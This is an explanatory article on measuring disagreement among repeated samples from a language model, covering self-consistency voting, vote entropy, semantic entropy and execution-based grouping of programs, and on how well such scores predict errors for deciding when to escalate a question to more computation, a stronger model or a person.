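# Using disagreement between repeated samples from one model to decide when to spend more on an answer

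## Repeated sampling, majority votes and the idea of escalation

A large language model asked the same question several times may give the same answer each time or several different ones. Developers use this variation as a rough measure of confidence. They draw several complete answers, count how many agree, and escalate the question only if the vote is split. They may then draw more answers from the same model, let it reason for longer, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. The method needs no extra training and no access to the model's internals, so it also works with models that companies offer only as a paid service. It assumes that the model is likely to fail on a question that splits the vote. This assumption can fail because a model can repeat one mistake in every answer, and it can give varied answers to a question that is not hard.

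### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Each complete answer drawn this way is one sample.

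A setting named temperature controls how far the draw strays from the top token. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of token *i* as

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

where *u* stands for the logits and *t* for the temperature. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the top token has a probability of about 67%. At 0.5 it rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

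Lower temperatures give better text but less variety. Holtzman and colleagues found that unrestricted sampling drifts into incoherence, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens are together likely enough to derail a passage. Many systems therefore sample only from the *k* most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (nucleus or top-p sampling). These settings matter when counting votes. Near a temperature of zero, five samples are nearly identical, so their agreement carries little information.

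A small chance of departing from the most likely token at each step adds up over a long answer. If the model picks the most likely token 99% of the time, it does so for every token of a 200-token answer in only about 13% of cases. Most departures only change the wording, but a few change a number or a plan, and the rest of the answer then builds on that change.

Greedy decoding does not remove the variation entirely either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The researchers traced the split to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together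 affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order gives slightly different logits. After the researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses matched. Both birthplaces are correct, so a comparison of exact strings would have counted a disagreement where the answers did not conflict.

Many current models no longer let developers set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of software documentation, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that include the setting, while Gemini silently ignores it. However, a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows GPT-5.2 accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". Developers can still send the same question five times to a model whose temperature they can't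 set, but they lose the usual way to control how much the answers vary.

### Chain of thought and the majority vote

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more problems when the examples in their prompt include a chain of thought, which is a series of written intermediate steps. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a final answer. When the example also showed the steps, the model computed 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

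The gains were largest on problems with several steps. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models, whereas on one-step problems it barely changed or fell. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the gains. Prompts that made the model output a row of dots before answering, or give its reasoning after the answer, did no better than ordinary prompting. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes chain of thought as a standard approach. Reasoning models write such chains, often very long ones, without examples in the prompt.

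A chain of thought can go wrong at any step, and there is usually more than one correct way to reason to a question's answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made use of this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, prompts the model for a chain of thought, draws many samples instead of one greedy answer, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the majority answer, meaning the most common one, even if it has less than half of the votes.

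In one of their examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? Greedy decoding on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, gave 60 − 20 = 40, which fails to subtract the last 15 miles. One sample subtracted both legs and got 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

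A majority vote can beat greedy decoding because the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it, and greedy decoding follows only one path. The greedy path may lead to 40 while many individually less likely paths lead to 25. If their combined probability is higher, 25 is the more probable answer. Counting final answers over many samples estimates this sum without listing every path.

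With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the text, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than a plain count. The model gave its right and wrong solutions very similar probabilities, so the weights added almost nothing to the information in the vote counts.

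The vote counts only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. When PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, its greedy answer was yes. One sample correctly answered no, but it cited slightly wrong populations for that city and Albany, New York. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Wang and colleagues expected the method to extend to open text only if there were a way to define when two answers agree.

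### From a vote to a spending decision

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency to raise accuracy, but they also suggested using it to gauge confidence. On GSM8K, accuracy correlated strongly with the agreement share, the fraction of samples that give the majority answer, so they suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. Later work built systems that use this signal. In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a type of system called a cascade. GPT-3.5-turbo answered first, and the system called GPT-4, which then cost 30 times as much per output token, only when GPT-3.5-turbo's samples disagreed.

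They assumed that a weak model's samples tend to agree on easy questions and differ on hard ones. The argument for this goes back to the original method, and it is that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, whereas faulty ones can reach many different answers. This is plausible for random slips, but less so for a question that invites one particular mistake, because the faulty solutions then reach the same answer too. Both kinds of error are common. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence. A misreading of the question is probably more likely than a calculation slip to recur in the next sample.

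Henry's trip illustrates the whole loop, here with invented samples. A system draws five samples and gets 25, 25, 40, 25 and 25. The majority answer is 25, with four of the five votes, so the agreement share is 0.8. The system compares this share with its escalation threshold, the score below which it spends more on the answer. If the threshold is 0.6, the system returns 25 and stops. Yue and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 usually balanced cost and accuracy in their experiments.

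Suppose instead that the samples are 25, 40, 25, 45 and 35. The majority answer is still 25, but its share is only 0.4, so the system escalates, spending more on the question before it answers. The extra spending is unnecessary here because 25 was already correct. If the samples are 40, 40, 25, 40 and 40, the share is 0.8 again, and the system accepts the wrong answer, 40, without further checks.

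Escalation can take several forms:

- The system can draw more samples from the same model and count again.
- It can have the model reason for longer, for example by raising the effort setting that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists in five levels from "low" to "max".
- An arbiter, which is an extra model call, can read the competing answers and pick one.
- A stronger and more expensive model can answer the question afresh.
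- Retrieval can fetch documents that contain a missing fact.
- A person can take over the question or check the answer.

Providers also offer some of this as a built-in feature. OpenAI's *gpt 5.6* guide describes a "pro" mode in which the model does more work on a difficult task and returns a single final answer.

Spending selectively matters more now than it did in 2022, when a sampled solution ran to a few sentences. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, costs $50 per million output tokens according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*. At that price, forty 100-token solutions cost 20 cents, while forty 10,000-token reasoning traces cost $20. A single vote that used the model's maximum reply length of 128,000 tokens would cost $6.40. Few applications can afford forty long samples on every question, and the model may answer most questions correctly on the first try. Even in 2022,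 Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 samples, which brought most of the gain.

The first round of samples also costs money. Suppose a strong model costs 30 times as much per answer as a weak one, and three questions in ten escalate. If one weak answer costs 1 unit, taking five weak samples per question brings the average cost to 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 14 units, compared with 30 for calling the strong model every time. With twenty weak samples, the average is 29 units, so almost nothing is saved. For reasoning models, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a single long trace already captures some of the uncertainty that would show up only across several samples of an ordinary model. If so, second and third samples from a reasoning model provide less information than they would from an ordinary model, while each costs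 more.

### Wrong, hard, or worth more money

People who take a split vote to mean that a question is hard tend to conflate three things: whether the answer is wrong, whether the question is hard, and whether escalating it would help.

An answer is right or wrong regardless of who gives it, and a benchmark's answer key shows which, but how hard a question is depends on who attempts it. Most GSM8K problems are manageable for GPT-3.5-turbo, but Yue and colleagues found them too complex for Llama 2 13B, a smaller open model whose samples often disagreed. They labelled a question "hard" whenever the weak model's majority answer was wrong. This is convenient for testing a cascade, but it treats hardness and error as the same thing. Under that definition, the weak model can never solve a hard question, and a trivial question counts as hard if the model slips on it.

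Extra computation helps only if it leads to a better answer than the system would have given without it. A wrong answer may stay wrong however much computation the system can use. Wang and colleagues gave UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, a task that required joining the last letters of four words. It scored 0.0% both with greedy decoding and with a vote over 40 samples. On a task about tracking coin flips, where guessing gives about 50%, the vote raised its score only from 50.4% to 50.5%. By comparison, a vote over 40 samples added 18 points for PaLM on GSM8K.

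The kind of extra work matters as well as the amount. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into a systematic part that all samples share, a random part that differs from sample to sample, and an irreducible part that comes from ambiguity in the task. Voting reduces the random part. If a model sets up the right equations but makes the same arithmetic slip in most samples, more votes will not correct it, but running the calculation as a program can. The paper cites a result on GSM-Hard, a variant of GSM8K with larger numbers, where OpenAI's Codex model scored 23.1% with chain of thought and 61.2% when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. An ambiguous question instead needs clarification from the person who asked it.

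Cai and colleagues present this matching of remedies to errors as a hypothesis, and they warn that a visible symptom does not identify its cause. Five samples may give scattered answers because the model made random slips around a correct solution, because it has no workable method for the problem, or because the question has two legitimate readings. A few more votes will probably settle the answer in the first case, but the tally can look the same in all three.

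## Turning a set of samples into a disagreement score

To measure disagreement, a system draws *K* samples, extracts the final answer from each, groups the answers that mean the same thing, counts the answers in each group, and computes a single score from the counts. Computing the score is simple arithmetic. Grouping is harder because it determines which differences count as disagreement.

The vote counts estimate the total probability of the reasoning paths that end in each answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines this probability as a function of temperature, so the same model has a different answer distribution at each temperature.

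### Five scores from the same votes

Let *p*₁ be the share of votes for the leading answer, *p*₂ the share for the runner-up, and so on. The table gives five common scores for two invented sets of ten votes.

| Score | Formula | Votes 6, 3, 1 | Votes 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | *p*₁ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Vote margin | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Vote entropy (nats) | −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* | 0.90 | 1.23 |
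| Number of distinct answers | count of groups | 3 | 5 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 1 − Σ *pᵢ*² | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The agreement share is the same in both cases because it ignores how the other four votes are split. The vote margin is smaller for 6, 3, 1, where the second most common answer has half as many votes as the first. The remaining three scores show more disagreement for 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, where the other four votes go to four different answers. A system that escalates when the margin is below 0.4 would escalate only the 6, 3, 1 question, while one that escalates when the entropy is above 1 would escalate only the other question.

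Neither ranking is right in general. Three votes for a single rival may mean that the question has two readings or invites a particular mistake, while four scattered votes look more like random slips around a stable answer. The margin then identifies the more worrying case. But scattered votes can also come from a model that has no workable method for the problem, and the entropy responds more strongly to that scatter. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) computes both scores at every step of a web-browsing agent, from a vote over what to click or type next. When a question has only two possible answers, the margin, the entropy and the pairwise disagreement all depend on *p*₁ alone, so they rank questions in the same order and the choice between them hardly matters.

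Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two votes picked at random differ, when the same vote can be picked twice. Some programs never pair a sample with itself. In the 6, 3, 1 case, 27 of the 45 remaining pairs differ, which gives a score of 0.60 instead of 0.54. For *K* samples, this second score is *K*/(*K* − 1) times the first, a factor of about 1.11 for ten samples and 1.5 for three.

Entropy also depends on the number of samples and the base of the logarithm. Five samples can reach at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and ten can reach 2.30. In base 2, the 0.90 in the table becomes 1.30 bits. A threshold copied from another system is therefore meaningless unless both settings match. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1 to get a confidence between 0 and 1. This gives 0.61 for the 6, 3, 1 votes and 0.47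 for the 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 votes.

### Grouping numbers, options and free text

Numbers and multiple-choice options need only an exact comparison after some cleaning. The program has to treat "25", "25.0" and "25 miles" as the same answer, and it needs a rule for responses that contain no answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked models to name a secret word and took the first word in each response that was on a list of 20 candidates. If no word was on the list, they took the first word of any kind, and if there were no words, they used an empty string. One of their four models left 14% of its responses empty. If empty strings match each other, the samples from a model that keeps failing to answer can appear to be in full agreement. If empty responses are dropped instead, three matching answers and two failures also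 count as full agreement.

Exact string comparison greatly overstates disagreement between free-text answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The paper calls this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

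To decide which answers to merge, they use entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other. The test has to run in both directions because "born in Queens" entails "born in New York City", but the reverse does not hold. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers and record their token probabilities, if the provider exposes them.
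2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own. Compare each further answer with one member of every existing cluster, and add it to the cluster where entailment holds both ways. If there is none, start a new cluster.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster.
4. Compute the entropy over the clusters.

The comparison includes the question, since "Paris" on its own is not a statement that could entail anything. In the third step, the probability of a single answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning *c* is the sum over all answers *s* that express it:

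$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

No system can list every possible answer, so it has to estimate both sums from the answers it sampled. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln *p* over the clusters they found, weighting each equally. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that an equally weighted average is correct only if the clusters are drawn in proportion to their probabilities, whereas this procedure counts each cluster once, however often it was sampled. In the Paris example, equal weights give 1.20 instead of 0.33 because London counts as much as Paris.

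In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) rescale the cluster probabilities to add up to 1 and weight each logarithm by its cluster's probability. For models whose token probabilities aren't available, they also define a discrete version that uses the fraction of samples in each cluster instead, which makes it the vote entropy after semantic clustering. The discrete version performed about as well in their tests.

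Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 1, but graded a separate answer sampled at 0.1. The score therefore applies to the question, not to the graded answer. A low entropy shows that most samples agree, but the graded answer could still fall outside the largest cluster. A system that returns the majority answer avoids this mismatch.

The entailment test makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained for the task, checked 300 of its judgments by hand, and found 92.7% correct on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The number of clusters also depends on the test's cutoff. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) merges two answers if the model gives entailment more than 50% probability in both directions, and a stricter cutoff would produce more clusters. Even a correct judgment may be unhelpful. When Farquhar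 and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, one sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The year does not entail the day, so the method found two clusters and flagged the question, although it did not ask for the exact day.

A paragraph with many claims needs another step, because two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and differ on others, or mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The method then computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This gives each claim in a long answer its own score, but requires several extra calls per claim.

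### Alternatives to the entailment test

Much of the newer work replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of similarity. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two correct descriptions of what happens to heated ice fail the two-way test because they present the information in a different order. It proposes comparing embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and should be similar for similar texts. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the clusters but forms them from distances between embeddings, requiring each cluster to be compact and well separated from the others. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) uses the similarity of every pair of samples directly, without clusters. A survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, also covers methods that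 treat answers as points in a network, with links weighted by the probability of entailment, and derive the score from the network's shape.

Graded similarity handles partial overlap better, but it can miss differences that matter. "The treaty was signed in 1918" and "The treaty was signed in 1919" share almost every word, so their similarity score may be high even though the answers conflict. A general-purpose language model can take the question into account when it compares answers. Lee and colleagues use one to merge actions such as "N/A" and "Not found" before they count votes. Each comparison requires another model call, and ten samples can require up to 45 comparisons.

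Liang and colleagues also tested whether grouping answers by meaning throws away useful information. In their experiments, how much the wording varied among answers with the same meaning correlated only weakly with whether the answer was correct. This supports ignoring that variation, at least for question answering.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Programs need a different test, because changing one character can alter a program's output and a complete rewrite may leave it the same. Bouchard and colleagues found that an entailment model put nearly all sampled programs into one cluster, so the entropy was close to zero whether or not the programs agreed. They replaced it with a language model that judges whether two programs would give the same output for all valid inputs. Running the code confirmed 93–97% of its judgments that programs were equivalent. It more often made the opposite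 mistake, wrongly separating about 10–18% of Python responses and up to 45% of database queries. These mistakes inflate the entropy, so they cause unnecessary escalation more often than missed errors.

Running the programs gives more direct evidence. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) defines two programs as equivalent if they return the same output for every possible input. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs, so the method runs them on a fixed set of test inputs and groups those with identical outputs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) instead uses symbolic execution, which traces a program's possible paths with symbols in place of concrete values. Test inputs can miss differences between programs. For example, if two programs behave the same except that one crashes on an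 empty list, they are grouped together unless a test includes an empty list.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, add a measure of how much the groups differ. They draw ten programs, run them on ten generated inputs and compute the distance *d* between two groups, which is essentially the fraction of inputs on which their outputs differ, with special rules for crashes. Their score is

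$$SDE = \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

If every distance is 1, this score equals half the pairwise disagreement. Suppose ten programs split five to five. If the two groups differ on all ten inputs, the score is 0.25, but if they differ on only one of the ten, it is 0.025. Vote entropy is 0.69 in both cases. A second version measures only how far the other groups are from the program the user will receive. If every distance is 1, it equals one minus the share of that program's group.

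When a task has several valid outputs, comparing outputs exactly would put correct programs in different groups. For these tasks, He and colleagues group programs by which conditions of the specification they satisfy. In their setting, sampling and scoring with execution took about 5.7 seconds per task, compared with 13 seconds for semantic entropy with a language model as judge. Bouchard and colleagues also prefer execution where good tests and a safe environment exist, and recommend their judge when the code cannot run, for example because it needs a private database.

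### How noisy a few samples are

Even with perfect grouping, a few samples give only a rough estimate of the leading answer's share. Suppose the model gives that answer with a true probability of 0.7. Out of five samples, all five give it 17% of the time (0.7⁵), four give it 36% of the time, and three or fewer give it 47% of the time. The same question can therefore score 1.0 on one run and 0.6 on the next, even though the model has not changed. The typical error of the estimated share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*), so halving it takes four times as many samples. Here the error is about 0.20 for five samples, 0.14 for ten and 0.07 for forty.

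Small samples also make the model look more certain than it is. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, three samples agree completely a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the agreement share averages 0.75 when the true value is 0.5. With five samples the average is still 0.69. The score also moves in coarse steps. Five samples can produce a share of 0.6 or 0.8 but nothing in between, so thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 have the same effect.

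Entropy calculated from a small sample tends to be too low because the sample may miss rare answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured the entropy of GPT-4o's programs on 175 coding problems. It rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for missing answers with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It uses the number of answers that occur exactly once, *f*₁. If many answers are this rare, the sample has probably missed others. The Good-Turing formula estimates coverage, roughly how much of the distribution the sample has captured, as 1 − *f*₁/*K*. For the votes 6, 3, 1, coverage is 0.9, and dividing the three observed answers by it gives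 an estimate of 3.3 answers in total. For 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, coverage is only 0.6, so the five observed answers give an estimate of 8.3.

The same idea can correct the entropy. The Chao-Shen formula multiplies each vote share by the estimated coverage *C* and gives more weight to answers that a sample could easily have missed:

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{C p_i \ln (C p_i)}{1-(1-C p_i)^K}$$

The Good-Turing correction raises the entropy of the 6, 3, 1 votes from 0.90 to 1.06 and the entropy of the 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 votes from 1.23 to 1.84. The Good-Turing estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a count based on entailment probabilities. On all four datasets and all five models they tested, their combined estimate from ten samples was closer to a 100-sample reference than the uncorrected entropy was.

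A biased score can still rank questions usefully, since the bias affects all of them. Bouchard and colleagues found that five samples predicted errors almost as well as ten, and He and colleagues lost little by cutting the number of programs and the number of test inputs to three each. Bias does more harm when a system compares the score with a fixed threshold, because a threshold chosen with ten samples will let through too many questions if the system later draws only three.

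### Temperature, prompts and reasoning formats

Changing the temperature can shift the score a great deal without changing accuracy much. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, asked a forecasting model 296 questions, ten times each, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The average agreement share fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest, and the number of distinct answers rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. A system that escalates when agreement is below 0.5 would accept the answer to a typical question at the lowest temperature but escalate the same question at the highest. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), nine small models answered 69% of multiple-choice questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0.

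If the temperature is too low, the samples miss alternatives that are plausible under the model. *HACK* (2025) reports more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. If the temperature is too high, the samples contain noise that has little to do with the model's uncertainty, as *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) notes. The best temperature varies between studies. Kuhn and colleagues predicted errors best at 0.5, whereas He and colleagues, working with code, got better results at 0.8 than at 0.2 or 0.6.

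A developer therefore has to tune the temperature for the task. Torrielli and colleagues chose the temperature at which the average agreement share matched the accuracy on a few labelled examples, and five labelled secret words were enough. *SIMBA UQ* instead draws samples at several temperatures and pools them.

This tuning is impossible with models that fix the temperature, and some models barely vary even when it is adjustable. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring* (2026), models marked work against yes-or-no criteria. At a temperature of 1, repeated calls agreed at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Single calls agreed with human markers at only 0.56 to 0.75. The models' judgments were consistent even where the human markers disagreed with them.

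Repeating one prompt captures only the variation that comes from random token choice. If asked for the population of Albany, for example, a model may always give the figure for Albany, New York, and its samples will agree even though the question is ambiguous. Liang and colleagues describe methods that vary the input for this reason. One method generates several clarifications of the question and compares the resulting answers, so that disagreement indicates information missing from the prompt. Another uses paraphrases of the question and also runs them on other models, so that the score also reflects sensitivity to wording and differences in knowledge between models. The paraphrases must preserve the question's meaning, because otherwise different answers may all be correct.

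Changing the reasoning format has a similar effect. Yue and colleagues drew some samples as chains of thought and others as short programs that compute the answer. An arithmetic slip in a written chain is unlikely to recur in a program, so four matching votes across both formats are better evidence that the answer is correct than four from one format. A misreading of the question can still appear in both formats. And if the model writes poor programs for some kind of task, the votes split for that reason, even on questions that it answers reliably in words.

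## How well agreement predicts a correct answer

A disagreement score is worth acting on only if wrong answers tend to show more disagreement than right ones. Researchers check this on questions with an answer key by computing the score without the key, then comparing it with which answers were right. There are three common ways to make this comparison, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

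### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a system answers each of ten questions by drawing five samples and returning the majority answer, and that six of its ten answers are correct.

| Agreement share | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six correct and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher share in 14 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher share in 4, and the two tie in 6. The AUROC is therefore (14 + 3)/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

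Calibration is the match between the score and the observed rate of correct answers. If the agreement share were a calibrated probability, all four unanimous answers would be right, but one is wrong. The expected calibration error averages the gap between share and accuracy in each row, weighted by the row's number of questions, and is 0.20 here. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0.24, no better than giving every answer a confidence of 0.6. Replacing each share with the accuracy in its row lowers the Brier score to 0.19 and leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order.

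Coverage and selective risk are measured at a particular threshold. If the system answers only when the share of samples that agree is at least 0.8, it answers 7 of the 10 questions (70% coverage) and gets 2 of those 7 wrong (29% selective risk). If it answers only when all the samples agree, coverage falls to 40% and selective risk to 25%.

A developer who can escalate three questions in ten needs the wrong answers to have the lowest scores. AUROC measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, so halving every score would not change it. Calibration matters more to a person deciding whether to rely on one answer, because they need to know how often answers with that score are right. Some papers average accuracy over all levels of coverage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that such averages depend only on how the score orders the questions,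 so they also measure ranking, not calibration.

A score with a good AUROC can also rank answers poorly in the range that a system uses. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) took four samples for each of 100 questions and scored each majority answer by combining the agreement share with six other signals, such as entropy and answer length. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.833. Of the 100 majority answers, 62 were correct, including 47 of the 50 with the highest scores. But only 6 of the next 25 were correct, fewer than the 9 in the lowest 25. Escalating the bottom half would have caught 35 of the 38 errors, while escalating the bottom quarter would have caught only 16.

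AUROC values from different papers are not always comparable. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) distinguishes between an AUROC pooled across questions and one that compares right and wrong samples for the same question. The pooled AUROC is the relevant one for escalation, because the system has to choose between questions. The same-question AUROC is relevant for weighting votes by confidence. A score can be good at one of these tasks and useless for the other. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, and found that they never significantly beat a plain majority vote.

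### Agreement and verbalized confidence in reasoning models

The simplest alternative to agreement is verbalized confidence, a number the model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence, which needs only one sample. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, by Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, compares the two on three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B). The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other STEM subjects, and a group labelled humanities that also includes law, business and psychology.

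For each question they generated ten samples, each with an answer and a confidence, and repeatedly drew two, five or eight of them to see how well the scores perform with that many samples. The verbalized confidence is the average confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. The combined score is the unweighted average of the verbalized confidence and the agreement share. If two samples both answer 25 with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the agreement share is 1.0, the verbalized confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925.

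The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Domain | Score | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Agreement share | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics | Verbalized confidence | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics | Average of both | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| STEM | Agreement share | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| STEM | Verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
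| STEM | Average of both | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Agreement share | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities | Verbalized confidence | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities | Average of both | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Agreement predicts errors less well than verbalized confidence in every domain and at every sample budget. In STEM and humanities, agreement among eight samples is only slightly better than the confidence stated in a single sample, which scored 0.738 in STEM and 0.685 in humanities. In all three domains, averaging the two signals with two samples works better than using either signal alone with eight, which saves a reasoning model six long traces per question.

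However, the margin in mathematics depends heavily on AIME, an American competition exam that supplied only 60 of the 2,730 mathematics problems but counts for a third of the average. On the other two mathematics tasks, the combined score with two samples does about as well as verbalized confidence with eight, averaging 0.816 compared with 0.812.

Agreement between two samples is a weak signal partly because the share can only be 0.5 or 1.0. A stated confidence can take a hundred values, so averaging it with agreement breaks ties. Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC from any average that gave both signals substantial weight.

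They also measured how similarly the two signals rank questions. The rankings were least correlated with few samples and in mathematics, and combining the signals helped most in those cases. As the number of samples grew, the rankings became more alike and combining the signals helped less.

How well verbalized confidence predicts a correct answer depends on how the prompt asks for it. In mathematics, a plain request for a confidence score gave an AUROC of 0.732, while a prompt to reflect on certainty during the reasoning gave 0.694. In the humanities, the reflective prompt did slightly better. A developer who changes the wording of the request therefore has to test the score again, whereas measuring agreement doesn't involve asking the model for its confidence.

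### Why long reasoning weakens the signal

Del and colleagues link the weaker signal from agreement to uncertainty that is already resolved within one long trace. On the question about Henry's bike trip, a reasoning model may first get 40, then account for the missing leg and answer 25. Its next sample may do the same, so the votes agree even though both traces included a wrong answer. Because the model states its confidence after the trace, that confidence can reflect uncertainty that the votes no longer show.

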